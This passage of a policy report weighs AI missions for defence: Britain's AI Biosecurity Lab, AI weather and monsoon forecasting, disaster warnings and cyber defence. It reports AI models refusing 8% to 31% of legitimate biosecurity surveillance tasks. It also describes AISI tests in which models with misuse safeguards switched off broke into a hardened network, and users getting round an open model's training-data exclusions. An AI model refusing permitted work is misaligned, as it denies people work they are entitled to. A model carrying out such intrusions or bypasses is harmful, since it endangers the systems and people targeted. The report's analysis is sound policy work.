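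The disagreement depends partly on how many deaths come from deliberate epidemics rather than natural ones. Suppose a country expects an average of 100 deaths a year from natural epidemics and 20 from deliberate ones. A neutral tool cuts the deaths in every epidemic by 10% but makes attacks 50% more frequent. Natural deaths fall to 90 and deliberate ones rise to 27, so the total drops from 120 to 117. If the country had started with 40 deliberate deaths, they would have risen to 54, and the total would have gone up from 140 to 144.

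Nobody knows these numbers well, but a funder can partly control how much a mission helps attackers. Using an existing model to develop a vaccine adds little to what attackers can already do, so in that case the reply to Moulange is convincing. His argument is much stronger when a mission would build and release a more powerful general design model.

Some steps in developing a vaccine matter far more to defenders than to attackers, who do not need a regulator's approval, a clinical trial or a factory that can fill a billion vials. AI that shortens these steps has much less spillover to attackers than AI that designs new proteins. The steps also take longer than protein design, so there is more time to save.

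### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain's October 2026 package has one clearly defensive aim and one that is more ambiguous. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its two initial tasks as detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The government is contributing £100m. OpenAI promised another £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100m in credits, access and technical support.

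The two aims do not do equally well on the four questions for testing an application.

| Question | Earlier detection | Faster vaccines and treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the output? | Mainly public-health and animal-health agencies | Drug developers, and anyone else who obtains the design tools |
| Does an attacker gain? | Very little, unless the lab reveals what its systems miss | Little from a finished vaccine, but more from a general design model |
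| How fast can each side act? | Agencies can respond quickly if they have laboratories and a plan | Defenders still need trials and factories |
| Does the advantage survive wide diffusion? | Yes, because more countries would be watching | Yes for finished vaccines, but probably not for design models |

Detection passes, and the second aim, developing countermeasures, passes if the lab releases finished products and keeps its general design models under tight control. The government's description covers the "discovery, development and testing" of countermeasures, so the lab could concentrate on the later stages. The lab will also work with Britain's medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed medicines, which could save time without helping attackers.

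The lab's wider remit includes preventing biological threats, but its initial tasks include neither attribution nor the screening of DNA orders. Both deserve early funding more than general protein design does.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well. Independence should help it hire specialists and change direction quickly. But a non-profit cannot close a farm or order a hospital to change its procedures, so its warnings will be useful only if the UK Health Security Agency and the Animal and Plant Health Agency act on them. Both agencies are partners in the wider biosecurity initiative.

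The announcement named no director, site or start date and did not say over what period the £100m would be spent, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Over ten years, it would come to £10m a year, enough to fund a good research group but hardly a national capability.

Up to two thirds of the lab's backing comes from two American companies, and none of that share is cash. The lab cannot use model credits to pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine, and the credits' value depends on prices the companies set. In its action plan, OpenAI also reserves the ability to "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". That is a sensible safeguard against misuse, but it means a foreign company could interrupt British biosecurity work.

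American policy could also change what a British scientist may ask the model to do. OpenAI rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and takes its definition from a U.S. executive order or whatever replaces it. Few people would object to the exclusion itself, but the U.S. government could change what it covers.

A model can also refuse legitimate work. In the tests by Bhasin and colleagues, OpenAI's models refused 27% to 29% of the surveillance tasks with one set of supporting software and 8% to 9% with another. Anthropic's models refused 18% to 31%. Trusted access should reduce these refusals, and the lab should test this before an emergency.

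The lab has some protection because it has more than one supplier. Google DeepMind may give it access to further models, and the British company Basecamp Research has promised its own biology models. The lab could protect itself further by negotiating a long notice period for any withdrawal and by regularly running its most important work on a second company's model. It should also keep openly available models on British computers. Guntoro and colleagues built their classifier on an openly available model, so some surveillance work can continue without a frontier company.

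### Safeguards a funder can require

A funder has the most influence before it pays, so safeguards belong in the grant agreement. The first decision is who may use hazardous data. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report published in August 2026, told Axios that governments should build large biological datasets to help cure diseases but use "tiered systems of access" for the parts most open to misuse. Most biological data is freely available today, which has served science well, so restrictions should cover only a small part of it.

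Excluding hazardous data from a model's training is not enough if anyone can modify the released model. Nabi reports that within weeks of the 2024 release of Evo 2's predecessor, users got around this safeguard by adding back viral data that the developers had excluded. A grant that limits training data should therefore also control who can copy the finished model.

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares many proposed safeguards by feasibility and likely effect. Its priorities include removing dangerous information from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, and checking usage records before a company makes the resulting DNA. A funder could make such filters and records a condition of any grant for a design tool. It could also require watermarks in AI-designed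 DNA. These would cost little, but the funder should not count on them to stop a determined attacker.

Staged release gives the funder several chances to stop. A new tool might go first to a few named agencies on a secure system, then to vetted laboratories abroad, and to the public only if independent testers find that attackers would gain little from it. The testers should use current AI models at every stage. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion said that research influencing policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

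Some research is risky mainly because of what the researchers publish. A funder can require reviewers from outside the project to read the paper, code and data before release and decide which parts should be public. Bhasin and colleagues published the overall results of their surveillance test and some examples from it, but restricted access to the full set of tasks. This lets other scientists see how well AI agents perform without making the sensitive details public.

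Every week of review also keeps the result from defenders. A deadline of perhaps 30 days would limit the delay for most projects, and officials could exempt low-risk work in advance. CASPER's wastewater data becomes more useful as more laboratories analyse it, whereas a model that designs viral proteins could do permanent harm if its developers release it too soon.

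## Selecting disaster prediction missions

Weather forecasts need few of the controls that biological tools do, and AI has greatly improved them. *The rains are coming* (Marcou, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team led by the chip company Nvidia presented an AI model that predicted global weather as well as expensive physics-based models. Weather services now run such models every day.

### How an AI weather model works

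A traditional forecast solves equations that describe how air, heat and water move. An AI model learns from past weather instead, in four steps:

1. Forecasters reconstruct the past. They combine old readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a physics-based model that fills the gaps. The result, which they call a reanalysis, estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals over several decades.
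2. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the next, typically six hours later. Training software compares the prediction with the reanalysis, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.
3. To make a real forecast, the model starts from an estimate of today's weather and predicts the next six hours. It then uses its own prediction as the new starting point, as Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps.
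4. Forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points, because small errors at the start grow quickly. If it rains in 30 of 50 runs, the estimated chance of rain is 60%. A set of runs like this is an ensemble.

Training a model to reduce its average error tends to smooth extremes out of its forecasts. Suppose 60 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely. Predicting 30 mm for both gives the smallest squared error on average, although that outcome is impossible. Lang and Magnusson report that the first AI models tended to produce forecasts that were too smooth and lacked small-scale features. This is a serious flaw for disaster planning, because the extremes do most of the damage.

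### ECMWF and the value of pooling money

Many AI weather models, including those from American companies, were trained on a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). This intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1975, is both a research institute and a round-the-clock forecasting service. It is supported by 35 states, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Most of these states are middle powers or smaller countries, and neither the United States nor China is a member.

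ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on 25 February 2025, and from an ensemble version on 1 July. Because ECMWF also runs one of the best physics-based models, it can compare the two directly. The table draws on Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* and, for energy use, the University of Chicago.

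| Measure | AIFS compared with ECMWF's physics-based model |
|---|---|
| Most weather variables, up to 15 days ahead | Errors typically 5% to 15% lower |
| Rainfall | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra notice |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially more accurate |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Generally less accurate, because AIFS makes storms too weak |
| Spacing of the grid | 31 km, against 9 km |
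| Energy to make one forecast | About 1,000 times less |

At best, a five-day rainfall forecast from AIFS is as good as a four-day forecast from the physics-based model. A one-day gain is large for a single new system. Marcou notes that a seven-day forecast today is as good as a three-day forecast was in the 1980s, so physics-based forecasting took about four decades to gain four days.

These scores are for the first version of AIFS. A second went live on 12 May 2026, alongside an upgrade to the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the second version's errors in predicting wave height are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded physics-based model. In December 2026 ECMWF added experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

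AIFS still depends on the physics-based system, which supplies the estimate of current weather that each forecast starts from. When ECMWF tested the first AIFS with starting estimates from the upgraded system, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% because the new estimates, though meant to be better, differed from those the model was trained on. Further training on the new estimates removed almost all of the problem. ECMWF is also trying to forecast directly from observations, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a first real-time version. For now, a country that closed its physics-based forecasting to save money would weaken its AI forecasts unless somebody else supplied the starting estimates.

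ECMWF publishes its global weather model, AIFS, on Hugging Face and develops it with open-source software. A middle power therefore has little reason to spend a mission's budget on another one. It can use an existing model and concentrate on a local problem that the global developers have ignored.

### India's monsoon forecasts

A farmer who sows after the first heavy rain of the season can lose the seed if a dry spell follows. India's weather service forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country. But this date is a poor predictor of when steady rain will begin elsewhere, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*.

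In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested whether six global AI models and a global physics-based model could predict the local date. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's core monsoon zone, most models were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. No model was best everywhere, and the forecasts were generally overconfident.

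The historical average is also too easy a rival, because a farmer with dry fields in late June already knows that the monsoon is late. In one region, the average gives a 9% chance that steady rain will start in the week after 26 June. If the rain has not yet come, the chance should be:

9% ÷ (share of years in which the rain has not come by 26 June)

That share is about 21%, so the updated chance is about 42%. A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than this updated historical estimate. Beyond one week, the AI models were not reliably more accurate on their own. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM with the updated historical estimate, and gave each source a different weight for each week ahead. The combined forecast was more accurate than any of the three sources alone.

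In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of the chance that steady rain would start in each of the next few weeks. The monsoon reached Kerala eight days early, on 24 May, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted this pause. Farmers who expected the monsoon to move north at its usual pace would have sown too soon. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was about 20% better than that of forecasts based on the historical average.

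Good forecasts sometimes arrived too late. The programme divided the area into squares about 200 km wide and sent forecasts to 28 of them. In seven of those, the steady rain had started before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues exclude these cases from the accuracy scores, which is reasonable for judging a model but makes the service farmers received look better than it was.

The ministry's telephone surveys in two states found that 31% to 52% of farmers had changed their planting decisions, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). These surveys cannot show whether the changes raised farmers' income. An earlier randomised trial in the state of Telangana, described in the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), is more informative, although it used a different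 monsoon forecast. Farmers who had expected a shorter season than the forecast spent 34% more on their crops before harvest, and those who had expected a longer one cut back. Food consumption rose by 7%.

The programme began with foreign researchers and donors but became a national service within a year, and India's own weather agencies built the system for 2026. It covers 3,196 blocks, or sub-districts, and gives new forecasts every Wednesday, with an error of around four days, according to Rediff (2026). Telangana delivers the forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* presents this as a way to reach people who read little.

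The official 2026 forecast for Kerala, which is separate from the block forecasts, put the monsoon's arrival at 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). The monsoon arrived late, and by mid-June it had stalled, with national rainfall 38% below normal (Sangomla, *India's monsoon has hit a pause*, 2026). In late June farmers had sown 21% less land than a year earlier, but by mid-August the shortfall was only 2% (IANS, *India's monsoon improves, eases risks for Kharif crop*, 2026). The rain had also returned, so this recovery can't be credited to the AI forecasts. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the block forecasts.

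### Floods, wildfires and earthquakes

A flood forecast adds two steps to a weather forecast. One model estimates how much of the rain will reach the river, and another estimates which streets the river will cover. AI can help with both steps, and better rainfall forecasts improve both estimates. Flood forecasting works best on large rivers, where water takes days to travel downstream.

Flash floods are much harder to predict. One square of the AIFS grid covers about 960 square kilometres, so averaging across it can hide a cloudburst over a single valley. The physics-based model has about 12 squares in the same area, which is one reason ECMWF still considers it indispensable. Marcou reports that the researchers behind India's forecasts want to predict individual storms and floods next.

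AI is more useful for estimating wildfire danger than for predicting a particular fire, because heat, wind and dry vegetation are fairly predictable but fires often start from accidents that aren't, such as a dropped cigarette or a broken power line. Suppose each of 100 districts has a 1% chance of a serious fire tomorrow. Officials should expect one fire on average, so they can move crews and aircraft into the region, but a 1% risk doesn't justify evacuating any one district. Once a fire starts, software that spots smoke in camera or satellite images can save time while the fire is still small.

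Earthquake prediction is the weakest of the three. Nobody can reliably predict the day and place of a large earthquake, and an AI model cannot learn from warning signs that instruments don't record or that may not exist. South Korea's small disaster model covers earthquakes too, but Asia Business Daily describes its aim as better analysis, not prediction.

Warning systems can detect an earthquake after it begins and send an alert ahead of the shaking. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 km away. If sensors and software need eight seconds to issue an alert, people there have about 20 seconds to take cover, and trains have time to slow down. A town 20 km away gets no warning because the waves arrive before the alert. Using AI to issue alerts two seconds sooner would help people at the edge of the area that gets no warning,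 but stronger buildings would help people at any distance, including those too close to be warned.

### Where the benefit is lost

Every forecast starts from observations. Masiwal and colleagues cite evidence that one-day forecasts in some poor countries are worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. They give several reasons, including the cost of producing forecasts, which AI can reduce. But AI cannot replace a missing river gauge. Missing historical data can matter less than missing current observations. Aitken and colleagues had 124 years of Indian rainfall records, and their combined model lost little accuracy when they gave it much less of this data. A mission that pays for gauges or data sharing may therefore improve forecasts more than one that pays for a larger model.

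Rare disasters pose a different problem because AI models have few or no examples to learn from. Many models learned mainly from the weather between 1979 and about 2018. A flood with a 1-in-200 chance of hitting a given place each year has only an 18% chance of occurring there in 40 years. A global model can learn from similar floods elsewhere, but it has no example of an event that would break every record. A physics-based model also makes mistakes, but its equations still apply to unprecedented weather.

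ECMWF has built some physical limits into AIFS, for example to stop it from predicting negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these limits substantially improved rainfall forecasts. But they only rule out impossible values, so a model that has them can still fail to predict record rainfall. Researchers can test for this weakness by removing the strongest storms from the training data and checking whether the model can still predict them. Until a model passes this test, an agency that issues evacuation orders should keep a physics-based forecast to compare with the model's.

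Forecasts bring little benefit if the people who receive them do not act on them. In one trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers who received weather and market updates by text did not change what they did. The Innovation Commission suggests that they may have overlooked the forecasts among up to 100 messages a month. For India's 2025 programme, researchers tested the wording of the forecasts with farmers before sending them.

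A mission should put its money into the improvements that would protect the most people, and these may not be improvements to the prediction model. As a rough example, suppose a system predicts 90% of floods, its warnings reach 70% of the people at risk, and half of those warned act. It then protects about 32% of the people at risk (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). Predicting 95% of floods would raise this to 33%, reaching 90% of people would raise it to 41%, and persuading 70% of those warned to act would raise it to 44%. The model is already the strongest part of the system in this example, though a science ministry will naturally want to work on it.

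### What early warning returns

The Innovation Commission estimates that India's programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer in 2025, or roughly $1m for 38 million people, including making the forecasts and testing the messages. Four randomised trials of weather services in different countries found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The lowest of these gains is about 185 times what India spent on each farmer.

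The economist Michael Kremer estimates that sending AI forecasts probably earns farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. In India in 2025, where the government spent 2.7 cents per farmer, that would require an average gain of $2.70, about half the lowest result from the trials. The claim is plausible, but Kremer co-directs the research initiative behind the forecasts and sits on the board of the charity that designed the messages. The 2.7 cents also excludes most of what made the programme possible, including satellites, rain gauges, the development of both AI models and a national list of farmers' phone numbers.

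A country without such a list would pay more. The Indian state of Odisha built a voice service for farmers that cost $0.76 per person a year with 1.4 million users and less than $0.20 with 5 million. At $0.20, a gain of $5 would still be 25 times the cost.

The evidence on floods is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In the Indian state of Bihar, forecasts two to four days ahead led people to prepare, which cut their medical costs by 30%, according to a study that the Innovation Commission cites. In Bangladesh, forecasts up to ten days ahead allowed people to evacuate in time and limited their financial losses. Both places flood often. A town that floods once a century would gain less from forecasts per year on average, and its residents would have less practice in responding.

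Forecasting also needs public money because farmers share forecasts with their neighbours, which multiplies the benefit but makes it hard for a company to charge for forecasts.

### Does forecasting count as differential technology development?

Disaster forecasting has almost no offensive use, but it also does very little to stop an attack. Moving £50m from humanoid robots to flood forecasting would probably make the country safer, but it would not narrow the gap between AI-enabled attacks and the defences against them. On this view, forecasting is good resilience policy but not differential technology development.

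Whether that is right depends on the hazard. Burning fossil fuels changes the climate and makes some floods and fires worse, so warning systems for these hazards count as defence in the narrow sense that they limit the damage from an older technology, as seat belts do. Earthquake warning doesn't, because technology causes very few earthquakes. But this doesn't answer the objection about pathogens and network attacks, the AI-enabled threats a minister is likely to have in mind.

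Disasters and attacks call for many of the same responses. A hospital needs backup power whether a storm or a hacker has cut off its electricity. India could use its list of phone numbers to send a warning about contaminated food as easily as a rain forecast. Natural disasters also happen often enough to keep these systems in working order, and staff who evacuate a hospital every few years will do it better than staff who have only read the plan.

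This reply is convincing for spending on response but not for spending on prediction. A £100m flood mission might put £80m into models and computing, and £20m into alerts, generators and exercises. At most, the £20m would help in an attack, and probably less would, because an attacker can deliberately disable the phone network or send false alerts. If half of the response capacity still worked, only £10m of the £100m would count as protection against attack.

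Reversing the split would raise that to £40m on the same assumption. The reversed split would often also be the better flood mission, because good global models are already free to use. But a country with too few gauges or radars to produce a useful warning should pay for those first.

The audit's broad definition of defence includes natural disasters, so all £100m would count as defence under either split. An adviser should also report how much of that money would help during an attack. Otherwise a government could appear to be preparing for AI-enabled threats when it had mostly bought computers for weather forecasting.

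## Selecting infrastructure and cyber defence missions

Better tools for finding software flaws can make attacks worse, a problem that flood forecasting doesn't have. The benefit goes to whoever acts on a flaw first, so officials should judge a cyber mission mainly by how soon fixes reach the machines at risk.

### The race to repair

A flaw stops being dangerous only after four steps:

1. Somebody finds the flaw and confirms that it is real.
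2. The software's supplier writes a correction, or patch, and checks that it does not break anything else.
3. The supplier releases the patch.
4. Each organisation that uses the software tests the patch and installs it.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to work out which flaw it fixes. Suppose this takes them three days. A web browser that updates itself overnight is safe before they finish, but a hospital that needs 60 days to install the patch is exposed for 57. Finding the flaw sooner or writing the patch faster would not shorten those 57 days.

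In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself between computers, disrupted hospitals across England. It hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Fifty-nine days earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited.

AI is now adding to the number of patches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major suppliers fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received more than a thousand security patches in October 2026. If 150 patches a month affect a hospital and its staff can test and install only 100, they will be 600 patches behind after a year. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the National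 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-security agency, says it expects the wave of patches to cover decades of postponed repairs.

Hospitals, utilities and small suppliers are slow to secure their systems for different reasons. A hospital cannot easily switch off a scanner that patients need, and the manufacturer may have to approve any software change. A water company's control equipment can last for decades, and engineers may be able to interrupt it only during planned maintenance. A small supplier may have no full-time security staff, yet be connected to the systems of much larger customers.

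In April the UK government (2026) promised a further £90m over three years to improve cyber resilience, including at small and medium-sized firms. Britain has about 5.5 million small businesses, so each would get about £16 even if they received all the money. It is much cheaper to repair the software they share, or to pay the companies that run their computers to install patches, than to help each firm separately.

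Attackers can also take more risks with AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes a hospital's server by mistake, but the same mistake by the hospital's own agent could do serious harm, so staff have to check its work.

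In early November 2026 experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which suggests that old, unrepaired flaws remain a more urgent problem than new ones. In December the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few hospitals can patch that fast, but most could disconnect an old scanner from the internet, which makes it harder for attackers to reach until it is patched.

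### What current models can do

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage an attack. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, without human help or a way in planted by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

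*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a cyber range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. No model had completed an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company network until April.

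Some of the test conditions helped the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several of them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- The network lacked the latest security updates, and one standard protection was off.

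The network was also small and had no real users, cloud services or ageing equipment, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack. AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test is strong evidence that a carefully configured network is no longer safe if nobody is watching it, but provides little evidence about a network whose staff respond quickly.

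### Five possible missions

A minister could fund faster repairs, safer software, better monitoring or stronger cryptography. These missions differ in who has to act and how much they help attackers.

| Mission | What it protects against | Who has to act | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws in shared software | Flaws in programs already in use | The people who maintain the software, then its users | High if findings leak before repair |
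| Rewriting code in safer languages | Whole classes of memory error | The people who maintain the software | Low |
| Proving that code is correct | Any departure from a written specification | A small number of specialists | Very low |
| Monitoring power grids with AI | Intrusions and faults in progress | Grid operators, day and night | Low if live readings stay private |
| Replacing vulnerable cryptography | Stolen secrets and forged messages | Almost every organisation | Very low |

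### Finding and repairing flaws in shared software

The best public model for a find-and-repair mission is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the U.S. agency DARPA ran until August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Seven finalists built systems that had to find the flaws and write working patches without human help.

In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and patched 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

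Newer models have surpassed these results in finding flaws. Little more than a year after the final, a typical Zero Energy run cost only slightly more than one DARPA task, even though the model had to work its way through a whole hardened network. The competition's scoring is still a good guide for a new mission, because teams earned points for patching flaws as well as finding them.

In a month-long British pilot, teams from nine public bodies used newer models to look for weaknesses in code that the government had already published. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model charges, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, though some were already known and under control. Staff repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

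The model charges come to about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. If checking and repairing each finding took ten hours at £50 an hour, this work would cost £500 per finding. A mission with £1m could then deal with about 1,900 findings, and 94% of its money would go on staff. In the pilot, AI agents also reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them. A mission that spends most of its budget on searching could therefore leave staff with more findings than they can check and repair.

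The teams found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they used. They got the best results by breaking the search into small steps and having an expert check anything important. When AISI tested its own cloud systems, the methods that required more human effort also gave more useful results.

Shared software is a good focus for a mission because one patch can protect thousands of organisations. But volunteers maintain much of it, and a report of 50 possible flaws may be more than they can handle. A mission should pay them to check reports and write patches. It should also keep the details of each flaw private until a patch is ready, then help hospitals and utilities install it.

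### Safer languages and mathematical proof

Preventing software flaws avoids the race to repair them. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Translating old programs into a safer language such as Rust, as DARPA's TRACTOR project does, would remove most of these errors, but a government can start by having new code written in a safer language.

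Google wrote more of the new code in its Android phone software in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Old code tends to become safer as engineers find its flaws, so replacing only the newest and most exposed parts can bring much of the benefit. A government could require safer languages in the new software it buys and use mission money to translate a few old programs that many services depend on.

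Safer languages like Rust do not prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as forgetting to check a password. The critical weaknesses in the British pilot included ways to get past a login, which a translation mission would not have fixed.

Mathematical proof can rule out logical mistakes too. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code always meets it. A small checking program verifies every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system for high-security devices. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

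AI could lower this cost considerably by writing the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checking program rejects any proof with a gap. People would still have to write the specification, and if they left out a requirement, the proof would not cover it. The method therefore suits small programs with a clear job, such as the code that checks whether a software update is genuine, much better than it suits a hospital's whole records system.

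### Monitoring power grids

A monitoring mission is designed to limit the damage when attackers get in. On a power grid, software can compare the readings from control equipment with what is physically possible. If 100 megawatts enter a line that normally loses 2, and a sensor reports only 80 leaving, the cause could be a broken sensor, a damaged line or somebody tampering with the data. The software can therefore also help operators find faults when nobody is attacking.

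Monitoring is useful only if somebody responds. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency staged simulated attacks on a water operator and a government organisation, and its testers got into both. The water operator quickly isolated them, but the government organisation received alerts and failed to act on them, according to Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. Two organisations are too few to compare sectors.

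False alarms also limit what a small utility can do. If its network records ten million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff will receive 1,000 false alarms a day. If one person can check 50 a day, the utility would need 20 people to check them all. Several small utilities could share a monitoring centre, but each utility would need somebody on duty with the authority to disconnect a system.

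AI could respond faster than people, but a mistaken response could cause a blackout, and an attacker might try to provoke such a mistake. An operator could let software isolate an office computer automatically while leaving decisions about the power supply to engineers. A grid mission should also pay for practice in running equipment by hand, in case the monitoring fails.

### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

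Encryption keeps messages secret, and digital signatures show that a message or software update is genuine. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the U.S. standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, which cryptographers chose to withstand quantum computers.

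Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now. They will now finish in the first half of 2027, moving critical systems first. British guidance allows much more time. In March 2025 the NCSC asked organisations to identify by 2028 where they use vulnerable cryptography, make the most important changes by 2031 and finish by 2035.

The British dates reflect expectations about quantum computers. An attack based on new mathematics might not need a quantum computer, so a country can no longer set its schedule by forecasting when somebody will build a large one.

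The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding when to start. An organisation is already too late if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until somebody breaks the old cryptography

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, begins migrating to new encryption in 2027 and takes eight years. The last records it sends under the old encryption, in 2035, must stay secret until 2055. If it finishes in three years, that date becomes 2050. Each year of delay also lets attackers copy more records that later migration cannot protect, because they can store the encrypted copies and read them once they break the old encryption.

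Few countries could meet the companies' date. An AI company controls most of its own software, whereas a country has thousands of hospitals, utilities and councils, some with equipment that cannot accept new cryptography. But a government could reasonably ask for these changes:

- Critical organisations finish their inventories in 2027 instead of 2028.
- Health records, state secrets and other long-lived data move to the new standards by about 2029, along with the signatures on software updates. A forged signature could make malicious software look like a genuine update.
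- Public bodies stop buying equipment that cannot switch to new cryptography. A pump controller bought in 2027 may still be running in 2045.
- Old equipment that nobody can upgrade keeps the 2035 deadline, but operators isolate it from the internet in the meantime.

A government can act without knowing which algorithms are weak, since it already planned to replace them. The main risk of moving quickly is breaking services, so operators should test each change and be able to reverse it. AI can help search code for old algorithms and test replacements. Systems should also be designed so that algorithms are easy to change again. Most of the new standards use lattice cryptography, which AI researchers are also studying, although Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

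Cryptographic migration has the least offensive spillover of the five missions, because stronger encryption gives attackers almost no help in breaking into other people's systems. It also has a clear end point. But little of the work is research, so a science ministry may not think of it as an AI mission.

### Britain's vulnerability centre and Cyber Shield

Britain's October 2026 package includes £70m for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan reports that £25m of the £60m for the National Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber-security companies. The government will also plan a regulatory sandbox where companies can try out AI security agents under supervision.

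The NERV Centre extends the idea behind the British pilots. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two of the pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws by October. In the pilot with published code, the public bodies could repair their own software, but a private water company or a foreign software supplier would have to act on many of the centre's findings. HM Treasury did not say when the tools would be ready or how far they could act without people.

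Ministers are considering stronger rules for hospitals and utilities through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A legal deadline for repairs would require organisations to act on the centre's findings, but a hospital with no spare staff would also need money. The centre could reserve part of its £70m for this. £20m would pay for 4,000 repairs at small organisations if the average repair cost £5,000.

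A national list of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers if it were stolen, so the centre should hold as little detail as possible and delete it after the flaws are repaired. It should also promise to report every flaw to the people who can fix it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that might have its own uses for an unknown flaw, and companies will cooperate more readily if they know the centre will not keep flaws secret for spying.

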